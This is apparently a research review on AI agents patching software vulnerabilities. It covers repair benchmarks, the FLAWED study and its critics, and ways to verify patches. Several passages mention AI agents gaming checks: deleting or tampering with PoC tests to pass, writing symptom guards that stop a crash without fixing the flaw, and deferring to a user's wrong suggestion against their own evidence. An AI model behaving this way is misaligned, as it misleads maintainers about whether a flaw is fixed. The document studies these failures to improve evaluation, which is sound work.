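No programming language has been consistently hard to repair. On PatchEval, Python had the lowest repair rate for all 13 systems in 2025 but the highest for most systems in 2026.

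Comparing languages across benchmarks does little to explain why some weakness classes are harder to repair, because the language studied varies with the class. Studies of memory flaws use C and C++, while studies of permissions mostly use languages common in web applications.

Build errors matter more for some classes than for others. Seven of Al-Maamari's 25 path traversal patches did not compile, so fixing every build error could have raised that class's repair rate from 20% to 48% at most. Only two of the 40 input validation patches did not compile, so build errors explain very little of that class's 0% repair rate.

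PHP code can be harder to repair because a program can decide while it is running which file to load or which function to call, so the source code alone may not show what will run. SlicePatch therefore runs the PoC and records which files and functions the program uses.

### Training data

A fix may be easier for a model to produce if its training data included many similar ones. This is plausible but difficult to test, because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often fixes for each class appear.

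Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the upstream fix. Some of these patches may be recalled from training, while others may match because the fix is obvious, since there are few ways to add a missing bounds check. The figure combines all vulnerability classes, so it doesn't show whether recall helps more with some than with others.

There is direct evidence that training on security repairs helps overall. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) further trained Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, on agents' recorded work on vulnerabilities. On a set of 190 recent vulnerabilities, with both a security check and a behaviour check, the share it solved rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line tasks, also rose, from 12.5% to 31.3%, so the model had probably learned a good deal about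 working as an agent as well as about fixing flaws.

A weakness can be common without having a standard fix. Missing authorization ranks fourth in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, so models' training data presumably includes many examples of it. But applications store and check permissions in very different ways, so a fix from one may be useless in another.

Models can also repair flaws whose fixes they have not seen. Wang and Meng identified 28 flaws that either became public after a model's training data ended or had no published fix. SlicePatch repaired every such flaw when it used GPT-5 or either of two Claude models, and more than 80% with each of the four other models. All 28 belong to well-known classes, so the models could still have learned the general pattern of the fix.

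### What a correct fix must take into account

The fix for a memory flaw depends on how large an object is, how long it exists, and what the rest of the program does with it. A sanitizer report usually gives the object's size and shows where the program allocated or freed it, but the model has to infer the rest from the code.

Shen and colleagues describe two inadequate patches. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged an array just before the code that overflowed it, but the same bad values could still overflow other arrays. In Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result.

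To repair **injection and unsafe parsing** flaws, a model mainly needs to know which inputs have a special meaning to the database, browser or file system that receives them. These inputs are the same in many applications, and standard libraries often handle them, so models can usually reuse a familiar fix. However, the fix can still miss a variant. Luo and colleagues rebuilt PatchEval's vulnerabilities and found that even some of the benchmark's own fixes missed variants. One blocked SQL injection written for MySQL databases but not for PostgreSQL, and another blocked path traversal with Unix-style paths but not Windows-style ones.

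Turning off an unsafe parsing feature can break programs that use it. In Al-Maamari's study, AI-generated patches for XML external entities passed 63% as many tests as the human fixes on average, compared with 94% for input validation. A fifth of the XML patches did not compile, which explains part of the difference.

**Permission and authentication** fixes depend on the application's own rules and how it records them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a patch for XWiki, a system for building wikis, had to check whether an account was disabled before reactivating it. The model Kimi K2.7-Code had not received the file that defined the relevant property, so it guessed the name "disabled". XWiki actually uses a property called "active", which it sets to 0 for disabled accounts, so the check had no effect.

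An agent can often find such names, and see where a check belongs, by looking at similar operations that already have one. Deciding who should pass the check is harder, because that may differ between operations. Models sometimes fix more than the maintainers did. One model's patch for Apache InLong, a system for moving data, also closed a second access-control flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

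**Other logic flaws** have little in common. The code of an infinite loop often shows what should make it end, so the model may be able to fix it from the code alone. But an input validation fix may depend on a file format's specification or on what other parts of the program accept. Most of the 40 failed patches in Al-Maamari's study compiled and passed nearly all the tests, as one would expect if the model added plausible checks without knowing which inputs were dangerous.

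### The same classes with different code in the prompt

Wang and Meng's results for SlicePatch show that changing the code a model sees can substantially change the ranking of classes by difficulty, which suggests that difficulty is not a fixed property of a class. The 96 flaws in their study came from 12 PHP applications and covered SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection, where an attacker makes the server run commands.

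SlicePatch first replays the proof-of-concept exploit and keeps only the code that runs. The model then picks out the lines where the attack takes effect, and ordinary program analysis traces back from them to find the code that affects them. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, this reduces about 1.8 million lines to 1,486. The model writes a patch from the remaining code, and SlicePatch tests it and returns any errors so the model can try again. Flaws took about eight rounds on average.

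With GPT-5, SlicePatch repaired 94.79% of the flaws. Wang and Meng checked the successful patches by hand as well as with the PoC and the side-by-side comparison. They also gave GPT-5 the entire application instead of the selected code, keeping the rest of SlicePatch the same, and tried one of Pearce and colleagues' old prompts:

| Code given to GPT-5 | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Command injection |
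|---|---|---|---|
| File with the flawed code removed | 18 of 67 (27%) | 11 of 22 (50%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Entire application | 25 of 67 (37%) | 1 of 22 (5%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Code selected by SlicePatch | 62 of 67 (93%) | 22 of 22 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Command injection has the highest repair rate of the three classes with the old prompt and the lowest with the entire application. With SlicePatch's selection, the differences between the classes are too small to mean anything. The class that appears hardest to repair therefore depends on the set-up.

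When GPT-5 received entire applications, 50 of its 70 failures occurred because the code was too long for the model to take in. The low repair rates for this variant therefore partly reflect which applications the flaws were in, and they don't show that the extra code confused the model. The other variants are better evidence of how extra code affects repairs. GPT-5 repaired 78.1% of the flaws when it received only the vulnerable function, and 72.9% when it received all the code that the PoC ran. It did best when the only code it received from outside the function was code that affected the flaw.

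These results may not carry over to classes such as authorization. SlicePatch needs a working proof of concept, and its attack generator can detect only the three classes tested, all of which have well-known fixes. The applications also vary widely, and 30 of the 96 flaws were in four programs with fewer than 15,000 lines each. SlicePatch found the right code on the first attempt for every flaw in ten of the 12 applications, but only one of 17 attempts succeeded in phpMyAdmin, a large database administration tool.

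## How the information given to the model changes the patch

Besides the code, a person asking an agent for a patch can supply a description of the flaw, a crash report, a PoC, build and test instructions, or a suggested fix. Correct information can make the agent much more likely to stop the reported failure, but it does less to make the patched program behave as its maintainers intended. Wrong information harms patches more than correct information improves them.

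### What an agent can receive

For the caption flaw in the picture viewer, an agent might receive any of these:

| Information | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory, a published description of the flaw | "A file with a long caption can crash the viewer" | Often does not identify the faulty code |
| Crash report | A stack trace that ends in the thumbnail function | The root cause may be elsewhere |
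| PoC | The file with the 500-character caption | Triggers the flaw in only one way |
| Build and test instructions | The commands that compile the viewer and run its tests | Contain nothing about the flaw |
| Suggested fix | "Check the length in the reading function" | May be wrong |

A description of the vulnerability may help a model more than the location of the vulnerable code. On PatchEval, Codex did much better in Shi and colleagues' test, which gave it the description, than in Tran and colleagues' test, which gave it only the location. However, the two tests may have differed in other ways.

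Benchmarks differ in the information and tools they give the agent. *CVE-Bench* gives it one of three task descriptions and lets it read, search and edit files and run Python tests. It provides no general command line, partly because the agent could use one to look up the real fix. The same agent can therefore have different pass rates on two benchmarks because of these differences alone.

### Build instructions and readable PoCs

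Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured the effects of two kinds of help separately. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and had the agent OpenCode, running the older model Claude Sonnet 4, try to repair each one. They then built each patched program, ran the proof of concept (PoC) ten times, and ran the project's existing tests and the developer's test.

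In the first experiment, the agent tried to fix every bug twice, once with the project's build and test scripts in the prompt and once without. It did not receive the proof of concept (PoC) in either attempt.

| Language | Bugs | Stopped the PoC: without scripts | With scripts | Passed the developer's test: without scripts | With scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
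| Go | 62 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| All | 112 | 74.1% | 77.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

An agent needs to build a program to test its patch. C and C++ projects use many different build systems, so giving the agent build scripts saves it from working out the right commands. Most Go and Rust projects use their language's standard build commands, which an agent can try without help.

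The 20-point gain for C and C++ is a difference of only five bugs, 23 instead of 18, and Le and colleagues ran each version of the experiment once. If the scripts made no difference and exactly five results changed by chance between runs, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. If more results changed, with some going the other way, the evidence is weaker. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

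The scripts had little effect on how many patches passed the developer's test. Two more passed in C and C++, one more in Go, and no more in Rust.

In the second experiment, the agent always had the scripts, and the researchers varied whether it also received the PoC. For Go, the PoC was a short program that called the vulnerable code, so the agent could read which call failed and how. For C and C++, it was an input file, often binary, that made the program crash.

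| Language and PoC | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Go, no PoC | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Go, readable program | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| C/C++, no PoC | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| C/C++, input file | 92.0% | 36.0% |

With the readable PoC, the agent stopped the failure in 59 of the 62 Go bugs, up from 43. But only four more patches passed the developer's test, 30 instead of 26. The number that stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test therefore rose from about 17 to 29. (The subtraction is nearly exact, because across all the experiments only one patch passed the developer's test while failing the PoC.)

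Stopping the PoC is weaker evidence that a patch works if the agent has already seen the PoC. About 60% of the Go patches that stopped it also passed the developer's test when the agent hadn't seen the PoC, compared with 51% when it had. Withholding the PoC would probably lose a few good patches, so a maintainer may do better to supply it and then test the patch with something the agent hasn't seen.

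The Go result may overstate what a typical bug report would achieve, because Le and colleagues wrote 37 of the 62 PoCs themselves and kept them minimal. The C and C++ result may understate the value of an input file, because the agent already had a sanitizer's stack trace and stopped 23 of the 25 crashes without the PoC, which left little room for improvement. However, the pass rate on the developer's test had plenty of room to improve, and adding the PoC did not change it either.

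### The FLAWED study

Le and colleagues gave the agent only correct information. The 1Password study mentioned earlier also tested what happens when some of the information is wrong. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe the method in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. The study was published on 6 August 2026 and was the first from Off-by-1 Labs, a new research unit.

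The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities with complex upstream fixes. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI, and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI.

GPT-5.5, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, each wrote patches in three settings: a single attempt, repeated attempts with the help of a validator, and free exploration. Each setting used nine prompts per vulnerability, which differed in writing style, instructions, tool output, and how correct and complete their information was. With 20 runs of every combination, each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, and the two models wrote 6,480 in total.

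Both models then graded every patch, including their own, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the upstream fix. The other 6,080 had these outcomes:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw without harming other behaviour ("clean") | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Closed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
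| Left the flaw open | 49.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

Even some of the clean patches were weak. 1Password classed more than a third of the patches in the first two rows as fragile because they blocked the route to an unsafe operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so the attacker's choice of characters no longer matters.

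The security firm Trail of Bits reanalysed the published data and found that clean rates for the six vulnerabilities ranged from 3% to 60%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points for the average. If the six were a random sample of complex flaws, the 95% interval for the true average would run from about 3% to 49%. Thousands of attempts at the same six flaws do not narrow that interval. Six flaws are also too few to show whether the differences in clean rate come from the weakness class, the code base or the size of the fix.

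### Correct and incorrect guidance

The suggested fix in the prompt made a large difference. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026) gives the rates in the first column below. The clean rates come from 山下 (Yamashita, 2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, a Japanese news report on a revised version of the paper.

| Suggested fix | Fixed the flaw | Clean fix |
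|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | – |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

The first column probably counts every patch that closed the original flaw, including those that damaged something else. It can't count only clean patches, because 1Password reports that only 31% were clean when all the guidance was correct.

A correct suggestion about the cause of a flaw raised the fix rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with no suggestion, and a wrong one lowered it by 35.2. On these six flaws, a suggestion would therefore have to be right about 71% of the time to raise the fix rate on average, so someone who is only guessing at the cause would do better to leave it out of the prompt.

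Assuming the two columns cover the same prompts, about half of the patches that closed the flaw were clean, whether the model received no suggestion or a wrong one. The wrong suggestion therefore seems to have reduced the number of successful repairs without making those repairs worse.

The models sometimes followed a wrong suggestion even when their own searches and commands had turned up evidence against it. According to Yamashita, the researchers think models running automatically may be more likely to go along with the user. The models also tended to close only the route the PoC took and miss a neighbouring route to the same flaw.

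eSecurity Planet reports that more detailed prompts also improved results from 51.8% to 76.3%, although the models still introduced some new flaws.

Each attempt, including automated validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a clean rate of 26%, each clean patch cost roughly $10, but someone still has to identify the clean ones. Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, quotes the paper's argument that this takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct fix. The argument is plausible for complex flaws, but 1Password did not measure how long reviewers needed.

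### A mistake that a maintainer also made

Mierczuk and colleagues also examined two patches from Patch the Planet, a project in which Trail of Bits and OpenAI repair open-source software. One was for freenginx, a web server that can run Perl code. An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote the patch.

The original flaw let Perl destroy a callback (code saved to run later) before freenginx used it. The agent's patch kept the callback in memory, but it left one vulnerable code path unfixed and added a new crash. When a request timed out, freenginx made the request unusable before releasing the callback. Releasing the callback could run Perl code that still tried to use the request, which crashed the server process.

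Trail of Bits accepts the criticism. The maintainer rejected the agent's patch and wrote a separate one, which closed all three vulnerable routes but caused the same crash. A report or PoC for the original flaw would not have revealed the crash, because it happened only when a patched server cleaned up after a request that had ended early.

### The dispute over the 26% figure

Trail of Bits published its critique, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, on 15 September 2026. The firm has a stake in the dispute because it is OpenAI's partner and the source of a patch that the paper criticised. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes in the project's first week.

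The critique's main argument is that the 26% figure combines ordinary working conditions with ones that disadvantage the agent. In two of the nine prompts, which account for 22% of the data, the researchers told the agent to apply a wrong fix. In one of the three settings, which accounts for 36% of the data, the agent could not build or run code. Both models ran at their default reasoning effort, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, and the researchers did not test whether a higher setting would help.

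The prompts with wrong fixes explain only a small part of the low clean rate, since 1Password's figure for entirely correct guidance is still just 31%. Maintainers also face bad guidance in practice. Trail of Bits' announcement of Patch the Planet describes maintainers who must separate real vulnerabilities from plausible but false AI-generated reports. But the researchers chose arbitrarily to put wrong fixes in two of the nine prompts, so the separate rates for correct and wrong guidance are more useful than an average over all nine, which doesn't estimate the success rate that any particular maintainer should expect.

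The ban on testing may have mattered more. When Trail of Bits selected the attempts in which the agent could run code and had not received a wrong fix, 2,634 of the 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits warns that blocking one exploit does not establish a complete repair, so 86% overstates the repair rate. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, 44% of the patches that stopped the PoC with the help of build scripts failed the developer's test. Trail of Bits does not give the clean rate for its 3,067 patches, which would have been a much better measure of how far testing helped.

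Some of the researchers' instructions also conflicted with their grading. They told agents that had a PoC to stop once the patch defeated it, but the graders looked for vulnerable routes that the PoC did not use. They also told agents not to change existing tests, although a correct fix sometimes requires it. For ActiveMQ, Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts treated an intended change in behaviour as a regression.

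Davi Ottenheimer is harsher in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin. Ottenheimer objects that the models graded their own work and that the study has no human baseline. Ottenheimer also accuses 1Password of deliberate disinformation and criticises an executive's politics, which have no bearing on the data. Much of the post's evidence comes from the paper, where the researchers disclosed serious grading errors. That disclosure weakens the charge of deliberate deception, although Ottenheimer points out that the abstract and the company's announcement don't mention the errors.

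Trail of Bits reviewed human developers' first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities that its engineers had reported to clients between 2024 and 2026, and 283 of the fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. These developers knew their own software, had detailed reports and expected a review, and the vulnerabilities were not selected for unusual complexity. The 12.5% therefore can't be compared directly with 1Password's failure rate, as Trail of Bits acknowledges. Ottenheimer notes that the first human fixes for both the Linux and freenginx flaws were defective, but two cases can't establish a rate.

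Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper's scholarship. The paper cites only 19 sources and says the field has very little prior work. It omits Meta's AutoPatchBench, for example, and researchers had been testing language models on security repairs since at least 2021. Hussain also objects to the use of the term "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. Hussain is a 1Password customer and used to work at Trail of Bits, as did all three of the paper's authors. These complaints are a reason to read the paper's broader claims with caution, but they don't change its counts.

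1Password also describes its hypothesis inconsistently. Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they expected the models to fail, or to add new flaws, more than 30% of the time. In its updated post, 1Password says it expected a success rate above 67%. The results fit only the first prediction.

1Password responded to its critics by revising the paper and the post in October, without Hoodlet's involvement. Both titles now refer specifically to complex, novel vulnerabilities. The company says the study modelled constraints that developers plausibly face, including default settings, limited budgets and incorrect guidance. It accepts that these constraints may have limited the agents' performance, and it has released all the patches so that others can check them.

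Wheeler notes that news summaries often left out that limit. Hoodlet discussed the study in a podcast episode whose title also omits the limit, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). A summary on 1Password's own research page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, applies the 54% failure rate to "AI-generated patches" in general.

### How far the results hold up

The clean rate depends on difficult judgements that the graders often got wrong. When a model graded its own patches, its verdict matched the human reviewers' verdict in 65.9% of the cases they checked. The two models disagreed on 36.8% of the patches.

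Some of these errors made the patches look better than they were. For the Linux flaw, the graders' reference was an upstream fix that contained an off-by-one error. The researchers found the same mistake in 248 patches, but the automated graders caught it in only 24. If the graders marked all the other 224 as clean, correcting this would lower the overall clean rate from 26.0% to about 22%. Counting those 224 patches as adding a new flaw could raise the share that did so from 4.5% to about 8%.

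The graders were too lenient on Chrome. Around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the use-after-free into a callback instead of removing it, and the graders accepted many of them as clean. The graders were too strict on ActiveMQ, so the true clean rate for these six flaws could be somewhat higher or lower than 26%.

The graders were more reliable on the simpler question of whether a patch had closed the original flaw, with self-grading matching human reviewers 87.7% of the time. If the same error rate applied to the whole study and every error made the models look worse, the share of patches that left the flaw open would fall from 51.5% to about 39%. That is still a high failure rate for these flaws under the study's mix of conditions, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary flaws. CyberScoop also points out that 1Password did not test more capable models such as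 Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The effect of wrong guidance is the firmest result. At the 87.7% agreement rate, even if every grading error had widened the gap between correct and wrong guidance, correct guidance would still have produced a fix about 53% of the time, and wrong guidance about 28%. Ottenheimer also accepts the result, but on the weaker argument that a 50-point gap would remain even if the grader were wrong a third of the time. Errors at that rate could explain the whole gap if they all favoured the same conclusion.

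## Checking that the vulnerability is gone

A security check looks for an attack that still works after the patch. If it finds one, the patch has failed. If it finds none, the patch may be complete, or the check may have looked in too few places. The main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Security check | Cost | What it can miss | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the PoC | One build and one run | Every route the PoC doesn't take | Any flaw with a reliable PoC |
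| Run related failing inputs | Some machine time or model use to generate them | Routes for which nobody has an input | Memory flaws, and others whose harm a test can detect |
| Fuzz the patched program | Machine time and a working fuzzing set-up | Code the fuzzer doesn't reach, and harm that causes no crash | Memory flaws |
| Static analysis | One scan, with no PoC needed | Mistakes that its rules don't describe | Classes with a recognisable code pattern, such as injection |
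| Manual review of the root cause | An expert's time | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | All classes, especially those that depend on an application's own rules |

Static analysis can cover code that no test has run, but a warning that disappears after a patch is weaker evidence of a fix than an attack that no longer works.

### Rerunning the PoC

Le and colleagues note that rerunning the PoC shows only whether the known crashing input still crashes. Even that test is reliable only if the PoC is sound. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examines PoCs and similar material from AI-driven vulnerability research. In 20 of 30 cases, the supposed sign of the vulnerability also appeared in the build meant to contain the official fix. This figure overstates the number of bad PoCs, because some of those builds came from outdated package sources that had never received the fix. But one PoC, for the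 encryption library OpenSSL, was plainly wrong. It left out a required argument, which crashes any version, so even a correct patch would fail the rerun.

A patch can also appear to work because the test never ran. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records one of three results: the attack worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, for example because the build failed or the test timed out. Inconclusive runs earn the patch no credit. *P2Patch* also undoes any change the patching agent makes to the PoC files, since an agent could otherwise pass by deleting the test.

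Passing the PoC is stronger evidence for some weakness classes than for others. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the developer's test on C and C++ patches that had already passed the PoC and the project's existing tests. Patches for null pointer dereferences and for buffer overflows on the stack, the memory that holds a function's local data, failed especially often. Patches for use-after-free flaws and heap overflows were more reliable. Yu and colleagues suggest that the usual fixes for the first two classes, a null check and a bounds check, are so familiar that models add them without looking for the underlying mistake. The models date from 2025, and the result for stack overflows is tentative because only 13 of the 209 flaws were in that class.

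### Related failing inputs

A stronger check is to try other inputs that reach the same flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues show why with plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the folder chosen for unpacking. The 2016 upstream fix required each file's path to begin with the path of that folder. But it compared the paths as plain text, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. The fix blocked the original attack, but the remaining flaw went uncorrected for more than nine years.

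The P2Patch system automatically searches for attacks that a patch fails to block. One AI agent writes a working attack on the reported flaw, and a second agent writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program for up to four rounds. Each new attack that works becomes another test the patch must pass.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the attacking and the patching agent. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the first attack. With three other models, the rate ranged from 31% to 47%. The system confirmed that each attack worked but did not confirm that it differed in substance from earlier ones, so the share of patches that left a separate gap may be lower.

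The researchers also wrote attacks that the agents never saw, all of which the upstream fixes block. Patches from a single attempt without a PoC blocked every such attack for 65 of the 101 vulnerabilities, and P2Patch's patches did so for 76. P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt, or about $15 more for each of the 11 extra successes.

A patch that survives the search may still be incomplete. After the second agent repaired a patch that had failed in the first round, the attacker found another attack that worked 37% of the time. In four runs, the attacker was still finding new attacks when the rounds ran out.

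In one case, having a PoC led to a worse patch. For CVE-2018-17297, an archive-unpacking flaw, the agent with a PoC fixed only one vulnerable route, while the agent without a PoC fixed more. The attacking agent found nothing wrong with the narrower patch.

### Fuzzing the patched program

Meta used fuzzing to check patches in AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ flaws that fuzzing had originally found. Each patch goes through three checks:

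1. The program must build and no longer crash on the original input.
2. The patched program must survive ten minutes of fuzzing.
3. Its internal state must match that of the program with the upstream fix, on inputs obtained from fuzzing.

Meta tested its simple retry loop on 113 of the easier flaws. With every model, patches for about 60% of the flaws passed the first check, but patches for only about 5 to 11% passed all three.

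Security experts then examined 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing, all by Llama 4 Maverick, and accepted five. The comparison of internal states rejected 32 of the 39 bad patches and none of the good ones, but the other seven bad patches passed every check. These success rates are out of date, because the models are from early 2025 or before and the retry loop could change only functions on the stack trace. The finding that a patch can survive ten minutes of fuzzing and still be wrong should hold for longer.

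Where fuzzing starts strongly affects how many crashes it finds. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues fuzzed each vulnerable program in two ways, for ten minutes each. Directed fuzzing, which started from the PoC and followed its path before branching off, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with four for undirected fuzzing, which explores the program broadly. AutoPatchBench uses only undirected fuzzing, so it probably misses many incomplete patches that directed fuzzing would catch.

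Both methods need a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test and a sanitizer or similar tool to detect failures, so they suit memory flaws. A fuzzer could send a web application thousands of requests that reveal other people's records and report no failures.

### Static analysis

The simplest check is to scan the patched code with a static analyzer, which examines code without running it, and see whether the original warning is gone. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which describes a system for repairing such warnings, reports that earlier repair tools often stopped there or asked a language model to rank the candidate fixes. The system it describes also builds the project, rejects patches that cause new warnings, and runs the tests.

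A patch can remove a scanner's warning without removing the flaw. In the picture viewer, a rule that checks only for a length limit before the copy would accept the patch that cuts captions to 64 characters, even though that patch leaves no room for the end marker. The warning may also have been a false alarm, because a scan doesn't show that an attacker can reach the code. A scan is therefore more useful for rejecting patches than for approving them.

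Li and colleagues describe PatchVerif, which checks patches using symbolic execution. This technique runs a program with symbols in place of specific values, so one pass can cover many inputs. Shen and colleagues suggest using symbolic execution to generate test inputs that reach both the code an agent changed and the code the upstream fix changed.

### Reviewing the root cause by hand

A human reviewer can use the crash report and the PoC to work out how the flaw arises, then judge whether the patch corrects that mistake or only guards the place where the program crashes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes this judgement as usually reliable but too labour-intensive for today's backlogs. The judgement is also hard to reproduce. Yu and colleagues examined earlier repair studies that relied on manual comparison with the upstream fix and found that none disclosed the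 exact criteria its reviewers used.

In the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues, two reviewers independently judged each patch that had passed the automated checks, without knowing which model had written it. They looked for unintended changes in functionality, weakened security code, tampering with tests or the build, and new security risks. They rejected one of 99 patches by Claude Haiku 4.5 but 26 of 92 by GPT-5.6-luna, so how much a review adds depends heavily on the model.

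The reviewers also accepted incomplete patches. About 22 of the 98 Haiku patches they approved failed to block at least one of the attacks that the agents had never seen. The review criteria did not ask whether a patch covered every route to the flaw, so this result doesn't measure how well experts judge root causes. A maintainer who wants reviewers to check every route has to ask for that explicitly.

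### How PatchBench tests a patch

PatchBench, published in September 2026, combines several of these checks. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, covering 16 weakness classes. Shen and colleagues prepared the tasks as follows:

1. They started with flaws found by Google's OSS-Fuzz and kept only those whose upstream fix lies outside the functions on the crash stack. They also required the chain of calls leading to the fix location to have little in common with the chain leading to the crash. Of all the functions in either chain, at most half could be in both.
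2. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, so that agents could not simply recall the published fix.
3. They wrote a reference patch for each flaw by removing unrelated changes from the upstream fix. They discarded tasks whose recorded fix missed the root cause.
4. They collected the crashing inputs from both kinds of fuzzing and kept those that the reference patch stops.

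The third step was necessary because official records can be wrong. In the source data, the commit recorded as the fix for an overflow in the graphics library Skia only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the PoC no longer caused a crash even though the flaw remained.

Each agent received the code, the PoC, the sanitizer report and the commands for building and running the program. It had no web access and could spend up to $5 per task. To pass the security check, the patched program had to run on all the collected inputs, including the original PoC, without a sanitizer error, whether it rejected an input or processed it. To solve the task, a patch also had to pass behaviour checks based on the reference patch.

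Shen and colleagues tested eight combinations of a general-purpose agent and a model, as well as the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge: Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck.

| Agent | Stopped the PoC | Passed the security check | Passed the behaviour checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
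| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
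| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

On average, the agents' success rate was 1.83 times as high when measured by rerunning the PoC as when measured by the full set of checks. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, or 31% of the total.

### What a passed check is worth

The results for the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much each check adds. Of its patches for the 213 tasks:

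- about 207 stopped the original PoC
- about 174 also survived the related inputs
- about 126 passed the behaviour checks as well.

Of the 207 patches that passed the PoC rerun, 126 were therefore right, or about 61%. That rises to about 72% if we count only the 174 that also survived the related inputs. Both figures are slightly too high, because when Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches that had passed everything, they found that 7.1% of Codex's, or about nine, left part of the root cause unfixed. Counting those nine as wrong lowers the figures to 57% and 67%.

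Stopping the PoC is weaker evidence of a solved task for some agents than for others. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the PoC almost as often as Codex did, but only 44% of the patches that stopped it solved the task. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands stopped far fewer PoCs than with GPT-5 but solved slightly more tasks, so comparing the two models by PoC alone would rank them in the wrong order for tasks solved.

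The 61% figure is probably too low for memory flaws in general, because PatchBench leaves out every flaw whose upstream fix lies on the crash stack, where agents tend to look first. But a maintainer can't always tell in advance which kind of flaw a crash report describes.

Symptom guards were the most common fault, accounting for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check. The proportion was similar for Claude Code and for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72).

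A symptom guard can pass a PoC test, as Codex's patch for RDKit did. The patch enlarged an array just before the point where it overflowed. The PoC overflowed only that array, so it now ran without an error, but other malformed inputs carried the same bad values to arrays later in the code, which still overflowed. A related input could have revealed these overflows, which the PoC did not trigger.

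Testing with related inputs does not catch every symptom guard. It rejected only 33 of the 81 patches, so at least eight of the 41 symptom guards passed these tests and failed only the behaviour checks. This can happen when a guard turns a crash into a wrong result, as in mruby.

### Larger budgets and specialised systems

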